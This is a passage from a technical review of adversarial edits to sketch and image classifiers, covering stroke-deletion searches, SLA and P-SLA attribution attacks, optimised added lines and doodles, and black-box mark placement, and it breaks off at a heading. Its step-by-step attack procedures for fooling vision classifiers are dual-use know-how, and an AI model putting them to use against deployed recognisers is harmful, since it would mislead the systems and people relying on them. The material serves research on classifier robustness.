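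The best edit also depends on whether we minimize stroke count or line length. Deleting B and C changes the label by removing two strokes and 28 units of line, while deleting A, C and D removes three strokes but only 22 units. Both deletions are irreducible, but pruning could not have found the second because the greedy search hadn't removed D.

A greedy search can account for stroke length by dividing each drop in the margin by the length of the stroke removed. In this example, it removes A, then D, then C, and finds the shortest edit in nine calls. This is partly luck, because the search still commits to one stroke at a time.

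### Deletion searches on real sketches

Each further deletion in the example lowers the margin, but real classifiers don't always behave this way. Sarvadevabhatla and Babu (2015), in *Sketch-Epitomes*, rebuilt TU-Berlin sketches one stroke at a time in the order people had drawn them, and classified the picture after each stroke. The classifier got one nine-stroke aeroplane wrong after the first stroke, right after the second, wrong after the third, and right from the fourth onwards. In reverse, deleting the last five strokes keeps the right label, deleting a sixth loses it, and deleting a seventh restores it. So a search can't assume that if deleting a set of strokes keeps the label, deleting only some of them will too.

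Sarvadevabhatla and Babu took each sketch that their classifier labelled correctly when complete and looked for the earliest point after which the label stayed correct, which takes n calls. They divided the number of strokes at that point by the total, which gives 4/9 for the aeroplane, and recorded zero if the first stroke was enough. The median was below 0.5 in 21 of the 50 categories they tested. In a typical sketch from those categories, more than half the strokes could be removed, starting with the last, without changing the label. The median was zero for apple and boomerang.

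The classifier was a support vector machine, an older method, with hand-designed image features, and it was 60.25% accurate. The experiment also deleted strokes only from the end of the drawing, so it can't show whether removing one early stroke would have changed the label.

Schneider (2020), in *Humans learn too*, deleted parts of strokes for the opposite purpose, to make drawings easier for a network to recognise. The search removed segments, the lines between consecutive pen points, from 7,680 Quick, Draw! sketches in 30 categories. It could remove up to 20% of a sketch's visible length and rejected any deletion that made a correct label wrong, so accuracy could not fall.

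When the search started by removing the segments that mattered least to the network's classification, accuracy rose from 89.7% to 97.1%. Removing some of the lines corrected the label for about seven in ten misclassified sketches. These counterfactual edits changed wrong labels to right ones, but they still show how often a label can depend on a small part of a drawing.

Schneider also compared this order with random deletion. In a version of the search designed to save drawing effort, both methods removed an average of about 220 units of line from a canvas 255 units wide. Accuracy reached 96.1% with the network's guidance and 91.4% with random deletion. Schneider then shifted every pen point by a random amount, up to 10 units along each axis. Accuracy on the shifted sketches was 95.5% after guided deletion but 88.1% after random deletion, slightly below the 89.5% for shifted sketches with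 nothing removed. The search rejected any deletion that broke a correct label, but random deletion had evidently still left some sketches closer to an error.

In another test, on a smaller set of categories, Schneider fixed the amount to delete and allowed the label to become wrong. When the search kept only the half of the segments that the network relied on most, the network's accuracy rose one percentage point from 95%. When it kept only a quarter, accuracy fell by 14 points. So a large deletion can be harmless if the search chooses it to suit the classifier, and the amount deleted is not enough to predict the effect.

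### How SLA and P-SLA score strokes and points

Testing strokes one by one takes a separate call to the network for each, but a gradient can estimate the importance of every stroke from one forward and one backward pass, provided that it can be propagated back past the rasteriser. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose two ways to do this for a trained classifier: stroke-level attribution (SLA) and partial stroke-level attribution (P-SLA), which scores individual pen points.

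SLA draws each stroke as an image of its own, S₁ to S_m, and adds the images together to make the full sketch X. Bresenham's algorithm still draws the lines, but addition is differentiable, so a gradient can pass from the full sketch to the separate stroke images. A plain sum would give every stroke the same gradient, since adding a little ink at one pixel has the same effect on the total whichever stroke image it comes from. The researchers therefore multiply each image by a mask ωᵢ, which is 1 on the pixels that stroke i crosses and 0 everywhere else. The attribution for stroke i is

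Aᵢ = ∂F(X)/∂X · ∂(Σ ωₖSₖ)/∂Sᵢ = ∂F(X)/∂X · ωᵢ,

where F(X) is the classifier's output. This is the ordinary gradient for each pixel, cut out along the stroke. Adding up the values gives one number per stroke. A long stroke can have a high total simply because it covers many pixels, while positive and negative values along a stroke can cancel out.

SLA can't show how to move a pen point, because the step from points to stroke images still has no usable derivative. P-SLA replaces that step with a renderer that shades each pixel p according to its distance from the nearest line:

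X(p) = σ(2 − 5d(p)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The distance d(p) is the smallest value, over all pairs of successive points, of

dist(p, vₜ₋₁, vₜ) + (1 − qₜ₋₁) × 10⁶.

The term dist is the distance from the pixel to the closest point on the segment between vₜ₋₁ and vₜ, which may be an endpoint. The pen state qₜ₋₁ is 1 if the pen is down and 0 if it is up. When the pen is up, adding a million to the distance makes the segment invisible.

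If 1 is black and 0 is white, a pixel exactly on a line has a value of 0.88. The value falls to 0.50 at a distance of 0.4 pixels, 0.047 at one pixel and 0.0003 at two. Suppose a whisker runs from (180, 120) to (230, 120), one pixel away from the pixel at (200, 121). Moving the left end of the whisker to (180, 120.1) brings the line 0.06 closer to that pixel and raises the pixel's value from 0.047 to 0.063. With Bresenham's algorithm, the image would not change.

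The score for a pen point follows from the chain rule:

Aₜ = Σₚ ∂F(X)/∂X(p) · ∂X(p)/∂vₜ.

The gradient for a pen point is calculated by multiplying each pixel's effect on the classifier's output by the pen point's effect on that pixel, then adding the products. Because the shading fades quickly, only pixels within about two pixels of the line contribute much. The gradient can therefore point to a small shift, but it can't show that the whisker would have more effect on the other side of the face.

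*Learning Geometry-aware Representations by Sketching* (2023) uses a related renderer, in which each pixel's value is an exponential of the negative squared distance to the stroke. It trains a system to draw, spreading the shading widely at first so that each stroke affects more pixels, then narrowing it to produce sharp lines. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues instead keep the constants 2 and 5 fixed.

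Differentiable line drawing existed before 2024. *Sketch-R2CNN* used it to train a sketch recogniser, and *Differentiable Drawing and Sketching* (2021) developed a rasteriser for training networks to produce strokes from images. The contribution of SLA and P-SLA was to use gradients to explain existing sketch models without retraining them.

It makes sense to use attribution to decide which deletions to try first, then check each one by running the classifier, because neither score measures the effect of removing a stroke. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the drawing, while a deletion turns the stroke's pixels from black to white. In the worked example, even exact tests of each stroke alone did not identify B and C, and a gradient only approximates those tests.

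### The deletion attacks

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues define two attacks that delete very small parts of a sketch. The SLA attack removes one stroke, S_adv, chosen from those no longer than a limit ε:

S_adv = arg max L(F(R(S − {Sⱼ})), y), taken over all strokes with |Sⱼ| ≤ ε.

S is the set of strokes, R renders the strokes left after a deletion as an image, and y is the true category. L is the cross-entropy loss, which rises as the classifier's probability for the true category falls, so the attack deletes the short stroke whose removal lowers that probability most.

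The P-SLA attack gives each of the T pen points in the vector sketch V a score,

ℓₜ = L(F(R(V − {vₜ})), y),

and removes the ε points with the highest scores.

The researchers describe the attacks as white-box and guided by attribution, but neither formula contains a gradient. As written, both require redrawing and reclassifying the sketch after each trial removal. On that reading, the SLA attack is the search from the start of this section that needs the fewest classifier calls, with a length limit added. It takes one call per eligible stroke, and anyone who can see the classifier's scores could run it. The P-SLA attack takes one call per pen point, or up to 448 calls for a TU-Berlin sketch simplified as in *Sketch-R2CNN*.

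The target was ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. The table gives its accuracy on each dataset before and after the attacks.

| Attack | Limit ε | Accuracy on Quick, Draw! | Accuracy on TU-Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.2% | 74.9% |
| SLA | 5 | 65.7% | 71.5% |
| SLA | 15 | 64.5% | 68.5% |
| P-SLA | 5 | 65.1% | 70.2% |
| P-SLA | 15 | 63.7% | 68.1% |

The drops range from 1.5 to 6.8 percentage points, or about 2% to 9% of the sketches that the network had labelled correctly. The Quick, Draw! results are unlikely to be due to chance, because the evaluation set contains about 400,000 drawings and a 1.5-point drop across all of them is about 6,000 extra errors. Still, every attack in the table left most correct labels unchanged.

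The SLA figures don't separate sketches that withstood the attack from sketches that had no stroke under the limit, and so nothing to delete. The paper doesn't report how many sketches had a stroke short enough to delete. If only a quarter of the correctly labelled Quick, Draw! sketches had one at the limit of 5, the attack would have succeeded on about 9% of those, compared with 2% of all correctly labelled sketches. The larger drops on TU-Berlin might come from a greater number of small strokes in its more detailed drawings or from its much smaller training set, and the results don't show which.

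The attacks can also miss deletions that change the label, because the deletion with the highest loss isn't always one of them. Suppose deleting one stroke from a sketch of a cat leaves cat at 0.40 and the next category at 0.30, while deleting another leaves cat at 0.45 and dog at 0.50. The SLA attack chooses the first deletion because it gives cat the lower probability, and the label stays the same. Choosing the deletion with the lowest margin would have changed the label to dog.

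Another weakness of P-SLA is that it ignores interactions between points when it removes several, as did the ranking that chose A and C in the worked example. It scores each point with all the others present and never updates the scores. A greedy version would remove one point, rescore the rest and repeat. For five deletions from a 448-point sketch, that would take 2,230 calls instead of 448.

The two attacks are hard to compare because ε is a stroke length in SLA and a number of points in P-SLA. Five points may make up a tiny curl or several long straight lines. The P-SLA formula also doesn't specify what replaces a removed point. If the drawing software joins the neighbouring points, the line cuts a corner, but if it lifts the pen, a gap appears. The paper mentions broken lines at limits of 20 or more, which suggests gaps. P-SLA's advantage at a limit of 5 (0.6 points on Quick, Draw! and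 1.3 on TU-Berlin) could therefore come from removing more line.

The results include no comparison with random deletions of the same size, so they don't show how much of the damage came from choosing the strokes well. Schneider's random deletions suggest the difference can be large, but those experiments used another network and tested for the opposite change of label.

The classifier was not especially strong either. Its 67.2% accuracy on Quick, Draw! is well below the 86.03% that *InkFM* reports for ResNet50. A classifier that makes more errors may also have more correct answers with margins close to zero, so a better one might lose less accuracy to the same deletions, but it would have to be tested separately.

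### What people judged in the study

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues describe the deleted strokes as imperceptible, and they kept the limit below 20 because longer deletions were visible. But their study with seven people tested whether SLA and P-SLA scores helped people understand a model, not whether the deletions were imperceptible. None of its questions were about a sketch's category after an attack.

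The participants were 20 to 30 years old and all had some background in AI research. Each answered 50 multiple-choice questions about SLA and 50 about P-SLA, in five groups of ten. In one group of questions, they saw four sketches with attribution scores and picked the only one that the classifier had labelled correctly. They succeeded 75.9% of the time with SLA and 76.3% with P-SLA, compared with 25% for guessing. When they had to pick the only sketch labelled incorrectly, they succeeded 63.4% of the time with SLA and 65.2% with P-SLA.

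In another group of questions, participants correctly identified the wrong category the classifier had given to a sketch 62.4% of the time with SLA and 66.3% with P-SLA. In a similar image retrieval task, they identified the wrong photograph a system had matched to a sketch 39.1% of the time with SLA and 37.2% with P-SLA. In the last group, they compared the scores from two classifiers, with accuracies of 73.8% and 57.1%, and identified the more accurate one 71.4% of the time with SLA and 68.7% with P-SLA.

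Each result is based on only 70 answers, from seven people answering ten questions each, so the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points even if the answers were independent. No comparison group answered the same questions without the scores. Participants may have picked the correctly labelled sketch partly because it was the clearest drawing.

In another small test in the same paper, the researchers used attribution to clean up sketches of shoes and chairs by deleting strokes or points that didn't help match them to a photograph. Five people compared the results with the originals and preferred the SLA version 78.5% of the time and the P-SLA version 57.1%. The researchers attribute the lower figure to broken lines. The retrieval system did slightly better with the P-SLA versions than with the SLA versions. For shoes, it ranked the right photograph first for 33.4% of the original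 sketches, 36.1% after SLA deletions and 36.5% after P-SLA deletions.

These preferences concern appearance, and the deletions were meant to help the system, not mislead it. Still, the preferences suggest that P-SLA edits are more noticeable than the number of deleted points implies. The attacks in the accuracy table count as adversarial stroke edits only if people still recognise the edited sketches, and nobody has reported checking this. Deleting a stroke that short probably leaves most objects recognisable, but a dot can matter if it is the only eye on a face.

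### Earlier and later experiments

Zhang and colleagues in 2018 and Ramakrishnan and colleagues in 2019 changed a drawing classifier's label by adding lines. Both groups aimed to advise users, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledged that some of their solutions might be adversarial. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues' later claim to be the first to study adversarial attacks on human sketches is therefore too broad.

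In 2022, Cheng and colleagues attacked their own stroke-based graph network. They added a stroke to turn a handwritten 1 into a 7 and moved the points of a handwritten 6 until the network labelled it 0. They reported that the attacks succeeded only by changing the digit's meaning. They also mentioned deleting strokes but gave no example of it.

Using a classifier to find the important parts of a sketch is an even older idea. In *Sketch classification and classification-driven analysis using Fisher vectors*, Schneider and Tuytelaars (2014) described a classifier that came close to human performance on TU-Berlin, and used it to estimate how much each part of a sketch contributed to recognition. The 2024 paper has a better claim to the first attack that makes a classifier mislabel drawings of objects by deleting short strokes or individual points.

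Later deletion experiments are hard to find, and no one seems to have published a deletion attack on a sketch transformer or a general multimodal model since. *On the Temporality for Sketch Representation Learning* (2025) tests transformers that take pen sequences, but it changes the order of strokes and points without deleting any. *SketchXAI* (2023), which predates the SLA attacks, scatters the strokes of a sketch and moves them until a stroke-based classifier recognises the intended category. Another version starts with the strokes in their original positions and moves them towards a different category.

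A basic version of the experiment would be easy to run on a multimodal model. The experimenter could delete each stroke in turn and ask the model to categorize the resulting picture, so a 20-stroke sketch would need 20 calls. Some of these models can give different answers to the same picture, so the experimenter should also submit the unedited sketch several times to avoid mistaking ordinary variation for the effect of a missing stroke.

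For a transformer that takes pen points, deleting a stroke removes visible line, but it also shortens the sequence and moves every later point earlier in it. To separate these effects, the experimenter could keep the deleted stroke's points in place with the pen marked as lifted, and compare the result with ordinary deletion. The two versions look identical on the canvas, so any difference in their labels must come from the sequence.

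## Finding strokes whose addition changes the label

A sketch with 20 strokes allows only 20 single-stroke deletions, but there are about 2.1 billion ways to add one straight line to a canvas of 256 by 256 pixels, counting one line for every pair of pixels. Testing them all at 1,000 drawings a second would take about 25 days. Allowing curves or more than one line increases the number of choices further. Unlike a deletion search, which has to stop when the canvas is blank, an addition search can always try another line. Without a limit on the number or length of lines, it will eventually change the label, if only by drawing a different object over the original.

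A search doesn't need to test every possible line, because lines that differ by only a pixel or two usually have much the same effect. It can start with a rough guess and improve it by following a gradient, or by trying random changes and keeping the best. SLA and P-SLA score only strokes already in the drawing, so they don't supply that first guess. But the pixel gradient behind SLA also covers blank pixels, so an experimenter could sum it along any proposed line to estimate the line's effect. The estimate would be crude, as it is for deletions.

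A classifier that takes pen sequences as input may also respond to where the new stroke falls in the drawing order. A 20-stroke sketch has 21 possible positions for the stroke, and it can be drawn in either direction, so a single added line gives 42 different inputs that look the same on the canvas.

### Finding a region of lines that work

The method that Zhang and colleagues used to correct rejected cat drawings relies on the network being built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") and zero if it isn't (the unit is "off"). As long as no unit switches between on and off, the network's scores are linear functions of its inputs, the coordinates of the lines' end points.

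Suppose that only one coordinate can change, the horizontal position x of one end of a new line, and that the network has just two ReLUs. Let the score for accepting the drawing minus the score for rejecting it be

max(0, x − 100) − 3 max(0, x − 140) − 20.

| Position x | Units that are on | Score difference | Positions the network accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | Neither | −20 | None |
| 100 to 140 | The first | x − 120 | Above 120 |
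| Above 140 | Both | 300 − 2x | Below 150 |

The network accepts the drawing when x is between 120 and 150. Within each row of the table, a linear inequality determines whether the network accepts the drawing, but no single linear rule covers all three rows.

The real network had 4,096 ReLUs, and the search could change up to 20 coordinates. Each on-off pattern gives one inequality per unit, which keeps the unit in its state, and one more that keeps the accepting score above the rejecting one. Finding values that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, or the best such values by some linear measure, is called linear programming. Standard software does it quickly, and can also prove that no such values exist. But 4,096 units have up to 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ on-off patterns, so the search examines only those close to one drawing that the network accepts. It has four steps:

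1. Find one correction that works. At each step, the search moves only the coordinate with the steepest gradient, and it stops when the network accepts the drawing.
2. Record which units are on. The inequalities for that pattern define the first region of accepted drawings.
3. Look for neighbouring regions. For each unit, a linear program checks whether the region contains an accepted drawing at the exact point where that unit switches. If it does, the search adds the region on the other side. In the example, the network accepts x = 140, where the second unit switches on, so the two accepted ranges join up. The search stops after 100 regions.
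4. Fit a box inside the regions, pushing its sides outwards for as long as it stays within them.

For one added line, the box gives a range for each of the four endpoint coordinates. The network accepts the drawing with any added line whose endpoints fall within those ranges.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a correction that is minimal, stable and symbolic. A symbolic correction is a region defined by linear constraints instead of a single drawing. The region is stable if it contains at least one correction that still works after any change up to a chosen size. For drawings, they required the region, a box, to span at least three pixels in every coordinate. A minimal correction is the stable region closest to the original drawing, measured by the number of coordinates changed, so each added line counts as four.

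The linear programs verify that every correction in the final box works, but a smaller one may exist elsewhere, and a failed search doesn't prove that no correction exists. One NIPS 2018 reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper considered the heuristic starting point one of the method's main limitations.

The search found stable corrections for 75 of the 100 rejected drawings. These corrections added between one and five lines, with an average of two, and each took about 13 minutes to find on a desktop computer. For the other 25 drawings, the search either found no starting correction or produced a region that was too narrow. Much of the running time was spent setting up the linear programs in Python, since solving one took only about seven milliseconds. Testing drawings on a grid would have been far slower, because just three positions for each of 20 coordinates make about 3.5 billion drawings.

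The reviewer who criticised the starting point also objected to the lack of a baseline, and suggested comparing each correction with the nearest accepted drawing in the dataset. Comparing each correction with the line segments the researchers had deleted would also suit this experiment well, because putting those segments back should normally make the network accept the drawing again. If adding one new line were enough when six were missing, the network would be accepting drawings quite unlike its standard picture.

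Extending the method to ordinary sketch classifiers would be difficult, mainly because of raster input. Additional categories are manageable, since each needs only one more inequality to keep its score below the chosen category's. The linear programs can describe possible lines because the coordinates are the network's input. If the input is a grid of pixels, the scores are still linear in the pixels for a fixed on-off pattern, but the pixels are not linear in a line's coordinates. The solver could then return a faint grey pattern that no pen can draw.

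### Optimising a fixed number of lines

Ramakrishnan and colleagues applied a more general method to the same drawing network. It needs gradients but doesn't require the network to use ReLUs. An outer search chooses a sequence of actions, and an inner search adjusts the numbers in each action. For a loan application, the outer search might choose between raising a credit score and shortening the loan. For drawings, the only action was adding a line, so the outer search tried one line, then two, and so on up to six. The inner search adjusted the end points of all the added lines at the same time.

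A requirement that the label must change gives the inner search nothing to follow, because the label stays the same until it suddenly switches. The researchers therefore adapted a loss that Carlini and Wagner had used in 2017 to attack image classifiers:

loss = c × max(0, other score − cat score) + total length of the added lines.

The scores are the network's outputs before it converts them to probabilities. The first term shrinks as the score for cat approaches the competing score, and is zero once the cat score equals or exceeds it. The weight c sets how much changing the label matters compared with keeping the lines short.

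The search also adds a penalty that rises exponentially as a line's length approaches the minimum or maximum allowed, 0.1 and 0.6 of the canvas width. If lengths can range from 0 to 1, the penalty is 1,000 at either limit but only about 0.05 for a line 0.01 inside it.

This invented example ignores that penalty. A drawing scores 1.2 for cat and 2.0 for the other category. Adding a line of length 0.3 raises the cat score by 0.5, and adding a second line of length 0.25 raises it by another 0.4.

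| Drawing | Cat score | Other score | Length added | Loss with c = 10 | Loss with c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 8.0 | 0.40 |
| With one line | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 0.45 |
| With two lines | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

With a weight of 10, each line lowers the loss, and the second changes the label to cat. With a weight of 0.5, the original drawing has the lowest loss, so a search would add nothing. Ramakrishnan and colleagues avoided guessing the right weight by starting at 100,000 and adjusting it during the search. They divided it by ten when the label had changed, so that length mattered more, and doubled it when it had not.

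After the label has changed, the search can lower the loss only by shortening the lines. If the second line's effect is proportional to its length, the search can shorten it from 0.25 to just over 0.1875 with cat still scoring highest. If the search runs to its end, it therefore produces a drawing that the network only barely labels as a cat, and a small drawing error could change the label back.

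To find an adversarial stroke edit instead of a correction, an experimenter can replace the first term with c × max(0, m(x)), where m(x) is the margin of the original category. The search then lowers the margin to zero, regardless of which wrong category scores highest.

### Whether the added lines are adversarial

Added lines solved 11 of the 16 cat sketches, but some of those lines looked arbitrary. Ramakrishnan and colleagues accept that the results may seem adversarial, but say it is hard to define the difference between an attack and reasonable advice. They point out that every feature change in their solutions is large enough to matter in practice. They also argue that most of their solutions still work when followed imprecisely, which suggests that they are not adversarial flukes.

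That last argument comes from a test on two loan models and an income model, not the drawing network. The researchers randomly changed every number in each solution by up to a set percentage and counted the solutions that still worked more than 80% of the time. Solutions for both loan models were quite steady, but only half of those for the income model tolerated changes of up to 3%. The steadier solutions were well past the point where the label changes, even though going further does not lower the loss.

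The same test would be fairer for drawings if it shifted every end point by up to a fixed number of pixels, because a 3% change moves an end point at 0.9 of the canvas width nine times as far as one at 0.1. A steady solution can still be adversarial. If a line across a cat's cheek changes the label wherever it lands, but people still see a cat, the steadiness makes the attack easier to carry out.

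It also isn't clear that the network was wrong to reject the 16 sketches. They came from Quick, Draw!, as did the cats it had learned to reject for not matching one standard picture. By that criterion, its mistake may have been accepting the sketches after someone added a whisker. The experiment shows that a few lines can change the label, but not that the new label is correct.

### Optimising lines and curves on photographs

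For larger tests of added lines, the evidence comes from photographs. Nara and Matsui (2023), in *Adversarial Doodles*, drew thin black curves over pictures of objects and animals to make a classifier mislabel them. Each curve was a Bézier curve with four control points:

B(t) = (1 − t)³P₁ + 3t(1 − t)²P₂ + 3t²(1 − t)P₃ + t³P₄.

As t goes from 0 to 1, the curve runs from P₁ to P₄, and P₂ and P₃ bend it to one side or the other. The four points give the search eight coordinates to optimise, and a differentiable rasteriser lets it adjust them all at once.

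The search first lowers the probability of the true category, regardless of the doodle's size. It starts to reduce the area the curves cover only after the doodle has fooled the classifier. When the researchers tried to do both from the start, the search often failed. To allow for the errors people make when copying a doodle, they also applied ten random distortions to the curves at every step, and accepted a doodle only if it worked under ten new distortions.

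The researchers tested 400 correctly labelled photographs on each of two classifiers, a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. Twenty people aged 32 to 68 then used drawing software to copy by hand the doodles that had changed the label.

| Classifier | Curves | Successful doodles out of 400 | Still successful when copied by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 64 | 52 |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 247 | 208 |
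| ViT-B/32 | 1 | 53 | 35 |
| ViT-B/32 | 3 | 171 | 131 |

Adding one curve changed ResNet-50's label for 16% of the photographs, and adding three changed it for 62%. Between 66% and 84% of the successful doodles still worked when copied by hand. The doodles were much less effective on a classifier that the search hadn't used, where the hand-copied versions succeeded less than 30% of the time.

Some doodles suggested simple rules. Three small circles made ResNet-50 label a helicopter as an aeroplane, and circles drawn on several other helicopters had the same effect. But Nara and Matsui acknowledge that some doodles destroyed the meaning of the picture. They asked people to copy the doodles but did not ask them what the altered photographs showed, so their success counts may include photographs that people would no longer recognise.

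*Human-Producible Adversarial Examples* (Khachaturov, Gao and colleagues, 2023) used straight lines as thick as those of a marker pen. Every 100 steps, the search adds ten random lines to the current set and calculates the gradient for each line's four coordinates. It keeps the lines with the largest average gradients, so that the set grows by one line. A large gradient shows that moving the line would have a strong effect, so the search keeps promising lines even if they have had little effect so far.

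In a random sample of 500 ImageNet photographs, adding one line changed a YOLOv8 classifier's label 15.2% of the time, four lines 54.8% and nine lines 81.8%. These figures count any change in the label, and the sample was not limited to photographs the classifier had labelled correctly, so some of the changes may have corrected a mistake.

Another version of this search allows for human error by shifting each end point at random by up to 2.5% of the image size and erasing a quarter of each line's pixels. Zhang and colleagues' minimum of three pixels on a 256-pixel canvas allows a smaller shift, about 0.6% in either direction. Four people copied the lines onto printed photographs with a black marker, and the researchers scanned the results. Printing and scanning changed the label of about a third of the photographs even without lines, so the researchers excluded those. Among the remaining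 photographs whose label the digital lines had changed, the copied lines also changed it 77.8% of the time if the search had allowed for errors and 46.2% if it hadn't.

With that allowance, copies of three to seven lines always worked, but copies of eight to 12 lines worked only 68.4% of the time. Khachaturov and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to copy many lines accurately. The percentages could come from as few as 27 drawings, eight of them in the group with fewer lines, so the difference is only suggestive. In another small test, four people stuck black tape around a paper cup without covering it, and the classifier changed its label every time, so an added line evidently doesn't have to touch the object.

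### Adding and refining strokes without gradients

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, show that a black-box search can find marks that change the label using only the classifier's probabilities, without gradients. Each mark is an opaque, rotated rectangle of a fixed size, typically 24 by 2 pixels, in a random colour.

The search first adds marks to the picture. It tries 25 random rectangles, keeps the one that gives the original category the lowest probability, and repeats until the marks cover enough of the picture. Then, for each rectangle in turn, it tries 25 replacements with the others in place and accepts those that lower the probability further. This second stage can revise the early, greedy choices.

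On 500 correctly labelled ImageNet photographs, the search changed ResNet-50's label for 98.4% at a coverage setting of 2%. It averaged 796 classifier calls and 0.22 seconds per photograph on a fast graphics processor. In a separate comparison with slightly shorter rectangles, refining the existing marks raised the success rate from 64.0% to 84.6% at a setting of 1%, where there is less room to add more, but only from 95.6% to 99.4% at 2%.

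The search switches from adding marks to refining when the average coverage across a batch reaches the chosen level, so the setting doesn't cap the coverage of each photograph. Photographs whose label has already changed receive no more marks, which keeps the average down while the search keeps adding to the rest. The most resistant photographs can therefore end up with more than 2% covered. Even 2% is a lot of marks, about 21 non-overlapping rectangles on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

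Marks that change the label on a screen may not change it on paper. When Gupta and colleagues photographed altered pictures with a phone, the success rate fell from 99% to 46%. Their search, unlike the two that allow for copying errors, doesn't make the marks robust to any kind of distortion.

### Adapting these searches to sketches

The success rates on photographs are a poor guide to those on sketches. Opaque marks on a photograph can work by hiding something. In one of Nara and Matsui's examples, a doodle covered the part of a crab that the classifier had relied on, and the classifier labelled the crab as an ant. A black line on a sketch hides almost nothing, because most of the canvas is blank and the existing lines are already black. A white rectangle would be invisible on the blank canvas but would erase the part of any line it covered, which makes it a deletion. Coloured rectangles,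 which worked better than white ones on photographs, have no equivalent in a black-and-white vector sketch.

A sketch also has much less drawn on the canvas. If a drawing on a 224-by-224-pixel canvas has 1,500 pixels of line, marks covering 2% of the canvas would add about 1,000 more, so it makes more sense to limit additions to a share of the existing line, or to one, two or three strokes.

People may also react differently to strokes added to sketches and to photographs. Most viewers can tell a black scribble from the photograph beneath it and ignore the scribble. In a sketch, the new line looks like every other line and can become part of the object, such as a whisker or a handle. A photograph classifier has probably seen few pictures with lines scrawled across them, whereas a sketch classifier was trained only on line drawings. That training could make it better at ignoring a stray stroke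 or more likely to treat one as a meaningful part, and we can't tell which from the results on photographs.

The search procedures carry over more easily. A version of STROKE for sketches could sample 25 straight black lines, add the one that lowers the margin most, and repeat until it had added three. It could then try 25 replacements for each line in turn. The whole search would take 150 classifier calls per sketch, or two and a half minutes for 1,000 sketches at 1,000 calls a second. Backward pruning would then remove any line that wasn't needed to change the label.

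Curve optimisation would be much slower. The doodle search took about 30 minutes per run, or about three weeks for 1,000 sketches on one graphics processor. Optimisation might still be worth using on sketches whose label random lines don't change, since it can adjust a curve more finely than random sampling can. Starting from the best random line, instead of a random position, would save some time.

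### Using sketch generators to propose strokes

Random lines seldom look like something a person would draw, and a penalty on length doesn't make them more natural. A generator trained on real drawings could produce better candidates. Zhang and colleagues tried a limited version of this in 2018, using a network trained to complete unfinished sketches to suggest which coordinates their search should change. Newer generators handle whole strokes and give much more control over them.

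*Generating Sketches in a Hierarchical Auto-Regressive Process for Flexible Sketch Drawing Manipulation* (Zang, Gao and Fang, 2025) presents Sketch-HARP, a sketch generator designed to let users intervene while it draws. For each stroke, it first predicts a numerical description from the strokes so far and a summary of the whole sketch, then chooses a starting position, and finally generates the pen movements. It samples the position and movements from probability distributions, so an experimenter can run it repeatedly to get a range of plausible strokes to test.

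Sketch-HARP learns to reproduce a given drawing and to output a signal when the drawing is complete. To get an extra stroke on a finished sketch, the experimenter would have to override that signal, and the generator has not been trained on what comes after it. Using the summary of a more detailed sketch from the same category might work better.

SketchMod, described in *Refining Strokes by Learning Offset Attributes between Strokes for Flexible Sketch Edit* (Zang, Sun and Yan, 2026), fits a user-supplied stroke to an existing drawing by adjusting the stroke's size, angle and position. For training, the researchers removed one stroke from each sketch, moved it, turned it by up to 90 degrees and rescaled it to between 0.3 and 2.2 times its size. The network then learned to restore its original position, angle and size. An experimenter could take strokes from thousands of other sketches, fit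 each one to the drawing with SketchMod, and keep those that lower the margin.

Zang and colleagues tested SketchMod on editing and reconstructing sketches, not on changing a classifier's label. In a test of ten systems, 42 people ranked the three best results for each edit, which earned three, two and one points. SketchMod averaged 1.74 points for added strokes, and the runner-up, an earlier system called SketchEdit, averaged 1.20. These rankings show which results people preferred, but not whether they still gave the drawings the same name.

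More natural strokes could make it harder to find an edit that fools the classifier but not people. A generator that has learned to draw cats will tend to add a missing ear or whisker, which would usually raise the cat score. Strokes from other categories are more likely to lower it, but they can also change what people see. In one example, SketchMod puts a bee's wing on a giraffe's back and compares the result to Pegasus. A dog's floppy ear fitted to a cat's head might change people's answer as well as the classifier's.

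Both systems also redraw the existing strokes, and the copies may differ slightly from the originals. If the label then changes, the cause could be a distorted outline instead of the new stroke. The experimenter should therefore copy only the new stroke into the original vector file before running the classifier.

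## Testing whether classifiers use the structure that people use

Suppose a search finds a stroke whose deletion makes a classifier relabel a cat as a dog, while people still call the drawing a cat. This shows that the classifier's answer for this drawing depended on the stroke. More evidence is needed to show that the classifier recognises cats by something other than the structure people use, because a classifier can rely on the same parts of a drawing as people do and still change its answer easily.

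### What a changed label can show

In this invented example, two classifiers score a drawing of a cat by adding up the evidence from its parts.

| Classifier | Outline | Ears | Three whiskers | Total for cat | Score for dog | Margin | Margin without one whisker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

If people rely mainly on the outline and ears, classifier A resembles them and B doesn't. But deleting one whisker changes A's label and not B's, because A's margin was already small. Someone who only counted changed labels would wrongly conclude that A is the classifier that differs from people.

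It is more informative to measure, over many drawings, how far the classifier's margin falls when each kind of part is missing, and to compare the result with how the same deletions affect people's recognition. The experimenter should delete some parts in pairs as well as alone, in case they are redundant.

A deletion may make a drawing harder to recognise even if 95% of viewers say "cat" both before and after it. Showing the drawings for a fraction of a second, or deleting more of each one, produces enough errors to rank the parts by how much people need them. If the classifier's margin falls most when the same parts are deleted, its brittleness probably comes from small margins. A different ranking would support the claim that it uses different structure.

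Added strokes are harder to interpret. An extra line can raise the score for dog without lowering the score for cat. That result shows that the line counts as evidence for dog, but it doesn't show how the classifier recognised the cat. Studies should therefore report both scores as well as the margin between them.

### Lines that people need

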